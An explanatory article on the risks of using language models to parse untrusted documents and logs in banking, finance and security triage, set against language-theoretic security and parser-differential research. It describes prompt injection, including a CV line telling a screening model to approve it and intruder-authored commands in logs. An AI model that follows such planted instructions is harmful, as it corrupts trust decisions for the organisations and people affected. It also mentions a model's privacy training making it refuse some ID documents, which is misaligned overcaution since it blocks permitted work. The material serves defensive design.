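# Risks of Using Language Models to Parse and Verify Untrusted Documents and Logs

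## How language models are used to read and check untrusted input

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many organisations now use these models to read documents and logs. For example, a bank might give the model a photo of a passport, a finance department might give it a signed contract, and a security team might give it lines from a server log. The model returns a short record with named fields, and other software acts on that record.

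Most of this material is untrusted input, meaning data whose content an outsider can choose. An applicant supplies the passport image, a counterparty drafts the contract, and anyone who sends a request to a web server chooses some of the text in the server's log. Attackers have broken into systems for decades through software that reads files from outsiders. A language model is an unusual example of such software, and the risk of using one depends on its place in the system and what its output can trigger.

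### One application, five stages

A bank that opens accounts online might ask an applicant to fill in a web form, photograph a passport and upload a PDF of an electricity bill as proof of address. The bank's software then processes the application in five stages.

The system receives the two files, checks their size and type, and stores them. It extracts the name, date of birth, passport number and expiry date from the image, and the name, address and date of issue from the bill. It then normalises these values, which means rewriting them in a standard form, so that "4 May 2026" and "04/05/2026" both become 2026-05-04. Next, it validates them by checking that the passport has not expired, that the bill is less than three months old, and that the names match each other and the web form. Finally, it decides whether to open the account, refuse it or pass the case to an employee. This is a trust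 decision, meaning a decision that grants something, in this case an account, based on the input.

Other fields use the same stages under other names. A finance department receives a supplier's contract, extracts the payment clause, normalises "net thirty from receipt of invoice" to a number of days, validates it against the purchase order, and decides what to pay and when. A security team receives an alert and its log entries, extracts the user and the command, normalises the timestamps to one time zone, validates the machine's address against a list of company equipment, and decides whether to close the alert or escalate it.

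### Grammars, parsers and the electricity bill

Conventional software handles the middle stages with a parser, a program that applies a grammar to an input, works out which part of the input matches which rule, and either passes on the resulting structure or reports failure. A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which strings of characters belong to a language. For the bank's standard date, the rules are: four digits, a hyphen, a number from 01 to 12, a hyphen, and a number from 01 to 31. The string "2026-05-04" belongs to that language, but "4 May 2026" does not. The string "2026-02-31" also belongs to it, even though the date doesn't exist, which is why validation follows parsing. A program that only accepts or rejects inputs, and does so exactly, is called a recogniser.

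Researchers in language-theoretic security want all software that handles untrusted data to treat valid input as a formal language and its own input-handling code as the parser for that language. The organisers of LangSec, the field's 2026 workshop, argue that a program can't offer any guarantee of correctness otherwise.

Nobody has written a grammar for electricity bills. Every supplier lays out the page differently, and suppliers redesign their pages without telling banks. A programmer can write a template for each known layout, but those templates fail on new ones. Grab, which runs ride-hailing, delivery and financial services in eight Southeast Asian countries, had this problem with identity cards, driving licences and vehicle registrations. Its older optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns a picture of text into characters, could not handle the variety of layouts. Commercial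 language models made errors in the region's languages and responded slowly. Grab therefore retrained an open model on its own documents and on synthetic images of Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian text. Accuracy rose by 70 percentage points on Thai documents and by 40 on Vietnamese ones.

### Who does this already

The fullest public account of an identity verification pipeline comes from Sun Finance, a Latvian online lender. *Sun Finance automates ID extraction and fraud detection with generative AI on AWS* (Kočāns, Magaznieks and Kiriasov, 2026) describes a market with 80,000 loan applications a month, about 60% of which went to a human reviewer. Mismatches between the extracted data and what the customer had typed triggered 80% of those reviews, and errors by the old OCR software caused 60% of the mismatches. Those errors therefore sent about 23,000 applications a month to human review.

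The team's first replacement, a general-purpose model shown the card images directly, did worse than the existing system. It got 61.8% of fields right, compared with 79.7% for the existing system, and only 43% of ID numbers. The model did poorly partly because its privacy training led it to refuse some documents. In the version that went live on 22 January 2026, OCR reads the characters, with a second OCR service for poor images. The model then sorts the text into seven fields, and fixed rules standardise dates and ID numbers. On 585 test images, this version was 90.8% accurate overall and 89.4% accurate on ID numbers. The lender's own staff reported these figures together with the cloud company that sold them the components, but the figures are not especially flattering.

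Larger banks also use AI to review documents. Citigroup used it to cut document review for account openings from 60 minutes to 15, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Used AI to Shrink a 60-Minute Document Review to 15 Minutes* (2026), and wants to automate 50 compliance-heavy processes. At the Dutch bank ING, a model extracts facts from the ownership records and financial statements that corporate clients submit in many formats and languages. Evident's *ING* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure the model alone because it covers the whole process, including checks by an analyst and a separate quality team.

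OpenAI (2025) describes a contract-review tool that its own finance department uses. In under six months, the department went from reviewing hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand, while hiring one extra person. The tool takes PDFs, scans and phone photographs with handwritten edits, retrieves the relevant passages, and produces a table of terms overnight. It marks non-standard terms and cites the reference material for each one. Finance staff then review the table and confirm how to account for each deal.

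Security teams have gone further in letting a model's output take effect without human review. At the software company Elastic, fixed database queries first close any alert they can explain, such as one where the address belongs to an employee who has just logged in securely. A model then assesses the remaining alerts. Its answer must begin with a line in a set format that gives a verdict (true or false positive), an assessment and a level of confidence. Ordinary code searches that line for the expected words and, if they indicate a false positive with high confidence, closes the alert without an analyst opening it. Elastic later reported that 92% of the AI's verdicts were correct, up from 60%, after its engineers gave the system more context about each alert.

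*Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, by Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino, reports that Databricks, a data-platform company, runs 17 models with specialised prompts over its low-severity alerts. The system has handled more than 18,000 alerts and escalated 3.2% of them. Analysts confirm or overrule the escalations, and the company uses those labels to measure quality. Because analysts do not yet review the other alerts, about 17,400 that ended in "monitor" or "close", the labels can reveal false alarms but hardly any missed attacks. The company plans to have analysts review such cases too.

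### How a model produces its answer

A language model starts by splitting the text of the electricity bill into tokens, which are short runs of characters. A common word may be a single token, while a passport number usually breaks into several. The model does not apply a grammar to the text. If the input is a picture, another component must process it first. In Grab's design, an image encoder converts the picture into numbers, and a projector translates those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside text.

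The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts generating output. In the bank's pipeline, the prompt contains the developer's instructions (return these fields, in this format) followed by the text of the bill, joined into one sequence of tokens. The model uses this sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence until the record is complete.

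A setting called temperature governs the picking. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the model picks that token with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose the bill carries the date 04/05/2026, the model has already written "2026-", and only two continuations are in play: "05" with a score of 2 and "04" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes May in about 73% of runs and April in the other 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12. As the temperature approaches zero the model always takes the top-scoring token. This makes the output steadier without making it any truer, because if the bill came from an American supplier the model will now write the wrong month every time.

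Developers can also force the answer into a fixed format, such as a record with named and typed fields. This is called structured output. It guarantees that the date field contains a well-formed date, but not that the date matches the one on the bill. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono point out that such records are themselves input to the next program, and that whoever influenced the prompt may also have influenced the records.

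Prompt injection happens when a model follows text in untrusted input as an instruction. It can happen because the developer's instructions and the untrusted input share one prompt, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on the comparison. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve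 it. The post concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

### Misreading, injection and disagreement

The bank's pipeline can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The model can misread a document even when no attacker is involved. Shapton and colleagues found that models do badly on hashes (long strings that serve as fingerprints for files) and on randomly generated names, because models rely on patterns and these strings have none. Passport numbers pose a similar problem, since the surrounding words don't help predict the next digit. A wrong digit also tends to pass a format check, because the result is still a validly formatted passport number. A subtler misreading occurs when the model infers a missing field from context and gives the bank a value that nobody submitted, whereas a recogniser would reject the document. Kočāns and colleagues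 count this ability to infer missing information among the model's strengths, and it is useful when a scan is smudged.

The model can also follow instructions in the data. An outsider who writes those instructions chooses the error, which will tend to favour the outsider, such as a more recent date on the bill or an address that matches the form. How often this works depends heavily on the model and the system around it, but outsiders have the opportunity in all three settings. For example, Elastic recommends trimming each alert to a handful of useful fields before the model sees it, and one of those fields is the command that someone ran on the machine. If an intruder ran the command, the intruder wrote part of the prompt. Elastic's engineers list prompt injection, invented facts and inconsistent reasoning between runs as reasons to use a plain query wherever one is enough.

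Disagreement between components is harder to spot, because each of them may be working as designed. Suppose the bill dated 04/05/2026 is submitted with an application on 20 July. The model records the date as 4 May, and the validation code accepts the bill as less than three months old. A separate compliance system reads the stored PDF, interprets the date as 5 April and treats the bill as expired. The bank has then opened an account on evidence that its own compliance software would reject. A more accurate model would not necessarily have helped, because both date conventions are legitimate. Reformatting data can also cause disagreement. Sun Finance's rules pad ID numbers to the length expected for each type of document, so another database that stores the number unpadded could fail to find the same person. Security researchers call these disagreements parser differentials, and attackers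 have exploited them in ordinary software for years.

How much harm any of these failures does depends on what happens next. At ING and in OpenAI's finance department, a person reviews the model's record before it takes effect. At Elastic, a confident verdict closes the alert. Sun Finance is somewhere in between. It calculates a fraud score with a fixed formula, in which half the weight goes to a model's inspection of the applicant's selfie and half to a search for backgrounds that match known frauds. A total of 75 or more counts as high-confidence fraud. If each part is scored from 0 to 100, a zero from the model caps the total at 50, so even an exact background match could not put the applicant in the high-confidence band.

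The last stage of the account-opening pipeline could likewise be a few lines of ordinary code that open the account when every check has passed. If one of those checks reads a field where the model has recorded that the address matches, the code is only acting on the model's conclusion about a file the applicant supplied. It is then unclear which stage is allowed to decide whether the account is opened.

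## Parser differentials: when two programs read one input differently

The two readings of 04/05/2026 on the bank's electricity bill are a mild case of a parser differential. Research on older software explains what causes such disagreements and when an outsider can exploit them.

### Input as a formal language

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) laid the foundation of language-theoretic security (LangSec) in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. Their starting point was that in many break-ins, an attacker sends a program input that its programmers never planned for. The program processes the input anyway, and the input drives it through a series of states that nobody designed. Security researchers call this accidental machinery a "weird machine" because an attacker can in effect write programs for it.

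Sassaman and colleagues want developers to check each input in full against a grammar before any other code processes it. Many programs instead check input while processing it. One function tests the length of a field and another, much later, its characters. If the later test fails, the program has already acted on part of a bad input. Momot, Bratus and colleagues call this shotgun parsing in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), because programmers scatter checks through the code and hope that one of them catches any bad input.

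Another LangSec principle is to use the simplest language that will do the job. A parser for a richer language needs more computational power, and anyone who finds a flaw in the parser may be able to use that power. It is also harder to check that two parsers for a richer language agree, and two programs that exchange messages are safe together only if they read those messages identically.

### What a computer can check about two grammars

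The Chomsky hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1950s, sorts languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. The simplest useful level is the regular languages, which a machine can recognise with a fixed amount of memory. The bank's standard date is regular because the machine only needs to track its position in the date and the digits that limit what may come next.

If a record can contain lists nested to any depth, the parser needs more memory, because it has to track which brackets are still open. It can do this with a stack, adding and removing items only at the top. A context-free language is one that a machine with one stack can recognise if it may guess which rule to apply. For example, a machine checking whether a string is a palindrome as it reads from left to right has to guess when it has reached the middle. A language is deterministic context-free if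 a machine with one stack can recognise it without guessing.

Suppose two programmers each write a grammar for the same format. Write L(*G*) for the set of strings that a grammar *G* describes. The programmers would like to know whether

L(*G*) = L(*H*).

An algorithm can always determine whether two grammars accept the same inputs if both are deterministic context-free, so the question is decidable. For context-free grammars in general it is undecidable, and no algorithm can answer it for every pair. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) surveys both results. LangSec researchers therefore advise designers to keep formats within the deterministic context-free level. O'Connor (2026) follows that advice in *CBCL*, a language for messages between AI agents, where even messages that add new vocabulary stay within the limit. The bank can't apply the advice to electricity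 bills because it doesn't design them.

Two parsers can accept exactly the same strings and still build different structures from them. Two calculators might both accept "8−3−2", yet one computes (8−3)−2 = 3 and the other 8−(3−2) = 7. A stricter test is whether two grammars accept the same strings and also give each string the same parse tree, which is decidable for all context-free grammars. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith, 2023) explains the method. It adds brackets around whatever each rule produces, so the calculators' readings become [[8−3]−2] and [8−[3−2]]. The brackets make each string's tree explicit, and the bracketed languages are deterministic, so the ordinary test for language equality works on them.

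These results don't cover many real formats. Most network protocols and many file formats have a length field, a number that gives the length of the next field, which a context-free grammar cannot express. If the length field has an upper limit, only finitely many files are possible, and a program could in theory look them up in a list, but Lucas and colleagues point out that the list would have more entries than the universe has atoms. PDF, the format of the bank's electricity bill, is harder still. Sassaman and colleagues count it among the formats for which no program can always decide whether an input is valid, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript.

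The practical advice has more evidence behind it than the theorem does. Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. They blamed shotgun parsing for 13 and the processing of invalid input for another 11, but attributed none to an overly complex language. The researchers were LangSec advocates applying their own categories, so 35 may be too high, but that bias makes it more significant that they blamed no bugs on language complexity. Undecidability explains why nobody can build a general tool that proves any two parsers equivalent, but most of the actual bugs had more ordinary causes.

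### Defining a parser differential

Ali and Smith start with a simple model of a parser differential. Two parsers, *P*₁ and *P*₂, both accept an input language *L*. For some valid input *w* in *L*, both accept *w* but build different parse trees:

*w* ∈ *L* and *P*₁(*w*) ≠ *P*₂(*w*).

After studying 18 published cases, they conclude that this model is too narrow. The troublesome input is often outside *L*, and both parsers accept it when they should reject it, then interpret it differently. In other cases the programmers had different languages in mind from the start.

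Zoom's chat system had a parser differential in 2022. The server and the receiving app both parsed messages in XML, a text format that marks structure with tags. Both accepted a character whose encoding broke the rules of UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, but one parser read the bytes as one character and the other as three. An attacker could therefore send data that the server parsed as one message and the recipient's app parsed as two. No specification defines how to read an invalid character, so neither reading was correct.

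Ali and Smith add that two programs can build identical parse trees and still interpret them differently. GitLab, a service for storing source code, had a front-end server that rewrote every upload request before passing it on. Some web software lets an extra header change a request's type. The front-end server ignored that header but the server behind it applied it, so an upload disguised as an ordinary request could bypass the rewriting. A tool that compared only the parse trees would have detected no difference.

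### Where the disagreements come from

Ali and Smith sort their cases under eight causes, and a single case can have several. Some cases involve programming mistakes. In others, two parsers disagree about where a field ends. For example, in 2003, one part of Internet Explorer stopped reading a web address at a particular character while another part read on, so users saw the name of a trusted site while visiting a different one. Zoom's flaw arose because one format was embedded in another, and an error in reading characters became an error in reading tags. GitLab's flaw arose because one program ignored a feature that the other supported.

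Parsers can also differ because of the specifications they follow. Programmers disagree about whether the part of an email address after the @ may contain an underscore, because email, domain names and host names have separate rules. The specification for JSON, a common format for the records that models return, recommends but does not require unique names within a record. If a record contains two entries called "address", one parser may keep the first and another the last. Similarly, when a URL repeats a parameter, the Go language's standard library returns the first value and Django, a Python web framework, returns the last, and neither has a bug because both document this behavior.

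The cases were chosen to illustrate causes, so they do not show how common each cause is. Two of the causes are directly relevant to pipelines that use language models.

#### Differences in normalisation

Normalisation removes differences only if every component applies the same rules. In 2020, F5's network equipment had one web server behind another. The front server normalised each requested address and decided whether to forward the request. The second server normalised the address again, but deleted an optional part that the front server had left in place. The address then pointed somewhere else, so an attacker could obtain files that the front server should have blocked.

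Normalisation can also merge things that should stay separate. Ali and Smith describe how OpenSSL treated two identifiers as different if one had extra leading zeros, but dropped those zeros when it printed the identifiers as text. Any program that relied on the printed text would treat them as the same. Sun Finance's padded ID numbers have the opposite problem, because one identifier can look like two.

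For this reason Ali and Smith want testers to compare two programs' normalised values as well as their parse trees. In a document pipeline those values are most of the output. The bank asks its model for a date and an address in standard form, and discards the original wording before the validation code runs. A second system that normalises the original file separately will apply its own rules.

#### A person as one of the readers

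The other cause is that a person looks at a display while a program reads the data behind it. Ali and Smith count this as a parser differential in which one of the parsers is human. For example, browsers used to warn users about an unverified certificate by repeating the name written in it, even though they had failed to verify that name. A user who saw a trustworthy-sounding company named in the warning might well conclude that the company was involved.

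A malware campaign that HP reported in 2022 relied on a similar confusion. The attackers named an attached file so that the PDF reader's warning, which included the name, looked like a statement that someone had verified the file. The sentence was ungrammatical, and Ali and Smith remark that the human reader "helpfully" corrects it, much as a lenient parser repairs bad input. In another case, control characters for right-to-left scripts made source code look harmless on a programmer's screen while the compiler read different instructions.

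Human review protects a pipeline only if the reviewer sees what the software read. A PDF can display one text while containing another, so an employee who compares a model's record with the page on the screen may not be checking it against the text the model read.

### The app that Android checked and the app it installed

An Android app is a ZIP archive with a digital signature, which lets the phone check that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them. One component verified the signature and another extracted the files for installation, each with its own ZIP parser. Researchers found several ways to make the two parsers read the same archive differently, and these flaws became known as Android Master Key.

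One flaw involved a 16-bit length field that the extracting component read as unsigned and the verifier read as signed. The same bits could therefore mean 65,533 in one program and −3 in the other. When the value was large enough, the verifier looked for a file's contents in the wrong place and checked different bytes from the ones the phone extracted. This was an ordinary programming mistake, and a careful test of the verifier alone could have caught it.

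Another flaw arose even though both parsers followed the ZIP specification. The ZIP format allows two files in an archive to have the same name and has no rule for which one to use. One component used the last file under each name, while the other used the first. An attacker could give a properly signed file and a malicious file the same name, and the phone would verify the signed file but install the malicious one.

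The cryptography worked, because the signature was valid for the bytes the verifier checked. According to Momot and colleagues, the eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs. That removes the disagreement even if the shared parser has faults.

### The name on the certificate

A browser that connects to a bank's website needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. This evidence is a certificate in the X.509 format, signed by a certificate authority. The authority is supposed to confirm that the applicant controls the website named in the certificate. The browser later compares that name with the site it is visiting.

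*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) examined how different programs read the names in certificates. The best-known case involves a character with the value zero. Some software stores text with its length and treats a zero like any other character, while other software treats a zero as the end of the text. An attacker could request a certificate for a name that began with a bank's address, continued with a zero, and ended with a domain the attacker owned. The certificate authority read the whole name, confirmed that the applicant controlled the domain at the end, and signed the certificate. A vulnerable browser stopped reading at the zero and accepted the certificate as valid for the bank.

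The authority had correctly checked the name as it read it, and the browser had correctly checked the signature, which was genuine. According to Momot and colleagues, the 2009 work demonstrated more than 20 differentials between X.509 libraries. Others involved certificates with several names, or numbers so large that some programs misread the type of a field.

*Systematic Parsing of X.509* (2018) redefines the format so that each input has only one reading. A simple machine with fixed memory does most of the recognition, and two string-matching steps then reject some of the inputs it accepted. The new format is technically more complex than LangSec's deterministic context-free limit allows, but the extra complexity is confined to those two small checks, so the format is still unambiguous and its parser always finishes.

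### Fourteen discrepancies in ten minutes

*PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) found new parser differentials in the software that people use to share AI models. Pickle is Python's own format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding that data, so loading a malicious one can run any program the attacker likes. Hugging Face, a platform that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, runs scanners on pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones.

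Pickle has no official specification. Python comes with two programs that load pickle files and a third, pickletools, that only lists their instructions. All the public scanners that Applegate and Kellas know of rely on pickletools. A scanner can therefore approve a file based on how pickletools reads it, and the user's computer can then load the file with a program that reads it differently.

Applegate and Kellas derived a grammar from the source code of the three programs and used it to generate random valid files. Their tool ran all three programs on each file and recorded whether any of them reported an error. For the two loaders, it also compared their final memory contents. In a week-long run, more than 42 million files triggered disagreements over errors, which had a handful of distinct causes. That run and a shorter one on larger files found 14 discrepancies in total, each within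 ten minutes of the start of its run. Thirteen were disagreements about whether to accept the file, a case that Ali and Smith's first model leaves out.

Four discrepancies were critical because pickletools stopped with an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. In a demonstration, a scanner printed an error and then a summary with zero files scanned and zero infected. The file ran a system command when loaded. Despite the different readings, the file would not have passed as clean if the scanner had rejected it because of the error. Applegate and Kellas also cite earlier research that found malicious models on Hugging Face using the same kind of gap, so attackers already know about it.

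An experienced auditor spent about 60 hours on the same code and also found 14 discrepancies, including ten that the tool had found. One of the other four could also defeat scanners. The tool missed it because it never generated a large enough number. Automated comparison finds differentials with little human effort, but some may remain even when it reports none.

Repairs have been slower. Python's developers had fixed six of the 14 discrepancies the tool found by the time of publication, including three of the four critical ones. They decided that some of the others were not worth the extra checks. It was often unclear which of the three programs should change, because there was no specification.

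### Strict and lenient parsing

The early designers of the internet advised programmers to send only careful, correct messages but to "be liberal in what you accept from others". This advice, known as the robustness principle or Postel's law, is nearly the opposite of LangSec's. It let programs from different teams work together even when the teams had read a standard slightly differently. Sassaman and colleagues want to restrict the principle, but they credit it with making an internet of compatible systems possible.

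Leniency is also useful when parsing documents, because honest people produce irregular ones. Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021), in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, discuss signed PDFs that someone later changes. A PDF viewer may still report a valid signature, although the page now shows something the signer never saw. Ali and colleagues call rejecting every PDF altered after signing "possibly too harsh", since people have good reasons to fill in a form after someone else has approved and signed it.

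The argument for strict parsing is that lenient programs usually repair faulty input by different rules, so they produce different versions of it. Apple's iOS had at least four XML parsers when a researcher disclosed a flaw called Psychic Paper in 2020. Several of them accepted a malformed comment but ended it at different places, so one parser skipped text that another read as content. Apps on iOS list their permissions in XML, and a malicious app could use this difference to grant itself permissions that Apple had never approved. The attack would have failed if all the parsers had rejected the malformed comment.

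Strict rejection does not help with valid input that has two meanings, such as a ZIP archive with duplicate names, so somebody has to change the specification. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) wrote *Maintaining Robust Protocols* for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design. They recommend that people keep revising standards and software to remove ambiguity, and they warn against applying the robustness principle too broadly. Momot and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer who must support a faulty partner should write the exception into the specification, so that every parser handles it the same way.

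Both proposals assume that someone maintains the format and that developers will follow it. Ali and colleagues reported in 2021 that few developers had adopted LangSec's methods, and that nobody had studied how usable its tools were. A bank can take a middle course by accepting an irregular bill from a customer without processing it automatically. An employee can then ask what 04/05/2026 means. This takes staff time, as Sun Finance found with its manual reviews.

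### When a differential is exploitable

Most differentials are harmless to security. Two programs may disagree about a file for years without anyone gaining from it. A differential becomes exploitable when the system grants trust on one reader's result and acts on another's. Call the readers *A* and *B*, and suppose that an outsider can choose the input *w*. The outsider needs an input for which

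trust(*A*(*w*)) = yes and trust(*B*(*w*)) = no,

in a system that checks *A*(*w*) and then acts on *B*(*w*). On Android, *A* was the signature verifier and *B* the installer. For certificates, *A* was the authority and *B* the browser.

The test also explains why Applegate and Kellas rated only four of their 14 discrepancies as critical. They looked for files on which the scanners' parser failed and a loader succeeded. A disagreement between only the two loaders may crash a program or corrupt data, but no scanner uses either loader to approve files for the other.

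The bill dated 04/05/2026 does not meet the test in the bank's current pipeline, because the bank opens the account using the same model reading that the validation code approved. If that reading is wrong, the bank has an ordinary error, and the compliance system's different answer could help the bank notice it. Suppose instead the bank checks the address the model extracted, but sends the payment card to an address that other software extracted from the same PDF. An applicant who could make those two addresses differ would pass the check with one and receive the card at the other.

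Security logs can also meet the test. When an intruder runs a command, the machine interprets and executes it. A model later reads the same command in a log entry and decides whether to close the alert. The intruder benefits if the model reads the command as harmless when the machine has already carried out the attack.

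## Whether a language model can serve as a parser

Android's developers removed the disagreement between the signature verifier and the installer partly by giving both jobs to one parser. A bank might try the same thing by having one language model read every electricity bill. The bank's other software would use the model's record instead of the file, so no second program could interpret the file differently. The model would then be the only component between an outsider's file and the bank's decision, which is where LangSec researchers want a recogniser.

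### How a model compares with a recogniser

Before building a recogniser, a developer has to state the language *L* that it accepts. A prompt that asks for the date of issue on "the attached electricity bill" doesn't define *L*, because it leaves open whether a final demand, a screenshot of an online account or a bill with one corner torn off counts. The developer can write longer instructions, but the model has to interpret those as well, and the only way to find out which inputs it will treat as bills is to try them.

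A recogniser also rejects every input outside *L*. The procedure that generates a model's output has no rejection step. At each position the model scores the tokens and picks one, so it produces text whether the input is a bill, a blank page or a holiday photograph. That text may well be a remark that the page is blank, but the model generates the remark in the same way it generates dates from a bill.

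Engineers can sometimes prove that two parsers agree if their grammars are simple enough. Language models have no input grammars to compare, so a bank can only run two models on sample documents and count the differences. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) used this kind of agreement in *ExtractBench* to establish the correct answers for real business documents. They provisionally accepted a value when several extraction systems all returned it, and a reviewer settled the disputed ones. They chose systems from different families because related systems share mistakes. Agreement between models is useful evidence about the sampled documents, but an applicant can submit a file unlike any of them.

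### Declining to answer

A developer can give the model a way to reject unreadable input, for example by allowing "null" (no value) in the date field and telling the model to use it whenever the date is missing or unreadable. But the same model has to apply that instruction. If the date is smudged and the model gives a plausible date a higher score than null, it will usually write the date. A firmer instruction may raise the score for null, but no separate program checks whether the date is readable.

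*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) attributes invented values to "completion pressure", meaning that a model that has to fill every field will produce an answer whether or not the field is clearly in the document. The paper proposes calling the model twice, once to fill in the fields and once to list whatever values stand out on the page. If the first call returns a value that the second did not list, the system lowers its confidence in that value. This gives the bank a warning, but both calls still depend on a model's reading of the page.

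A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. *ExtractBench* (2026), an unrelated benchmark from the company Contextual AI, counts omissions, where the model misses a value that is in the document, separately from hallucinations, where it supplies a value for a field that should be empty. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms.

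Explicit instructions don't reliably stop models from inventing text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The prompt told models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read the page. In one region with no recoverable text, most of the models shown still wrote plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests they came from patterns the models had learned from Spanish prose, not from faint marks on the microfilm.

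Models also decline to answer less often when damage to an image is hard to notice. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) measured how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained from questions it could not answer from the image. The model scored 43.3% when the image was extremely dark or blurred, but 26.2% when a mask hid only the relevant part. An identity card with glare over one digit is more like the masked images than the dark ones.

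Training can help. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 items made from identity cards, receipts and other documents with parts blurred or covered. Models had to copy every character a person could still read and leave a blank for the rest. GPT-4o scored 30%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35%, while a small open model that the researchers trained for the task scored 58%. Some of that gap probably reflects the unusual answer format, because GPT-4o scored only 23% on the clear characters even though it nearly matched the trained model on ordinary text recognition. The trained model did learn to leave blanks more often, but still far from every time it should have.

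### Words, names and numbers that are not on the page

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, sometimes replace what is on a page with more likely text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* by altering about 5% of the characters in passages from the web and printing the results as clean, legible pages. A faithful transcription would include every misspelling. They ran 15 systems on the full dataset, which has 1,455 documents in English, Chinese and Korean.

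The table shows results for English pages with the inner letters of some words shuffled. Tesseract is traditional OCR software and olmOCR is a model specialised for reading documents. The others are general-purpose models.

| System | Error rate on altered words | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Error rate on clean pages | Error rate on unaltered words of altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
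| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 0.42% | 3.76% |

Restoring the original word is strong evidence of rewriting, because that word doesn't appear at that position on the page. The misspellings also raised olmOCR's error rate on unaltered words about ninefold. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B were equally accurate on clean pages, so a bank that compared them on clean sample bills would have had no reason to prefer either. Gemini's result shows that a model can be as faithful as traditional software on this test.

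When Lee and colleagues told two of the smaller models not to correct anything, the extra errors fell by roughly 30 to 50%. The instruction also made both models slightly worse at transcribing clean pages.

To find out why models rewrite words, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original word instead of the altered one in 4.9% of cases when the letters were shuffled, in 6.0% when similar-looking letters replaced them, and never when the replacement letters were random. It rewrote short words most often and restored no shuffled word of eight letters or more. Measurements of the model's internals showed increased attention to the altered words, so it had not simply overlooked them. The model rewrote a word when its internal representation of the altered version stayed close to that of the original. An unusual surname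 one letter away from a common one may therefore be at more risk than a passport number.

The altered words contained only letters, so Lee and colleagues ran a separate test on ten-character product codes, which resemble passport numbers, in 150 real documents. Models that read the page images directly had a median score of 68.6% on a measure that penalizes both missed and spurious codes. Pipelines that first transcribed the page with an OCR system and then passed the text to a model had a median of 93.5%. Sun Finance also got better results when it ran OCR before its model. However, the pipelines in Lee and colleagues' test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final step, while the direct readers were small open models, so the OCR step may not explain the whole difference.

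Models can change names even when the page is legible. In the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues found that models added people to lists of names, replaced one person with another, and swapped countries. In most of the substitutions they show, the original text was clearly readable. They give examples but no count, so the frequency of such errors is unknown. In an archive of human rights abuses, even a rare substitution can put the wrong person in the record.

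Models make related errors with dates and amounts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested commercial systems on 750 images of cheques. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 incorrect ones, mostly because it listed every string on the cheque that looked like a date. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake less often, and about 65% of its dates were correct. Those dates were visible on the cheques, but in an example from *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), the document gives a tax of 2.32 and the model returns 4.32, which any format check would accept.

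### Why a silent repair is harder to catch

When older OCR software misreads a smudged surname, it often produces a string that isn't a name. The string doesn't match the web form, so the application goes to an employee. Sun Finance paid for many such reviews, but its staff could see that something had gone wrong. If a language model turns the smudge into an ordinary surname, staff lose that sign of an error.

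Comparison with the web form will still catch many wrong names, but it won't catch a wrong date on the electricity bill, because the applicant never typed that date in. If the date is unreadable and the model supplies a recent one, the validation code will accept the bill as less than three months old, and nothing later in the pipeline will trigger another check.

The comparison can also fail if the model has access to the expected answer. Lee and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-4B could not read a highlighted word, it sometimes returned a prominent word from elsewhere in the document. If a bank includes the applicant's typed name in the extraction prompt, the model might copy that name into the record, so the names would match even if the document contained a different one. Developers can avoid this by keeping the form data out of that prompt.

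When a language model corrects errors in a document it transcribes, it also removes evidence. A misspelt company name on a bill may be a sign of forgery, and software that reads only the transcription will miss it if the model has corrected the spelling. The correction also creates a parser differential, because an employee who opens the original file will see different text from the transcription.

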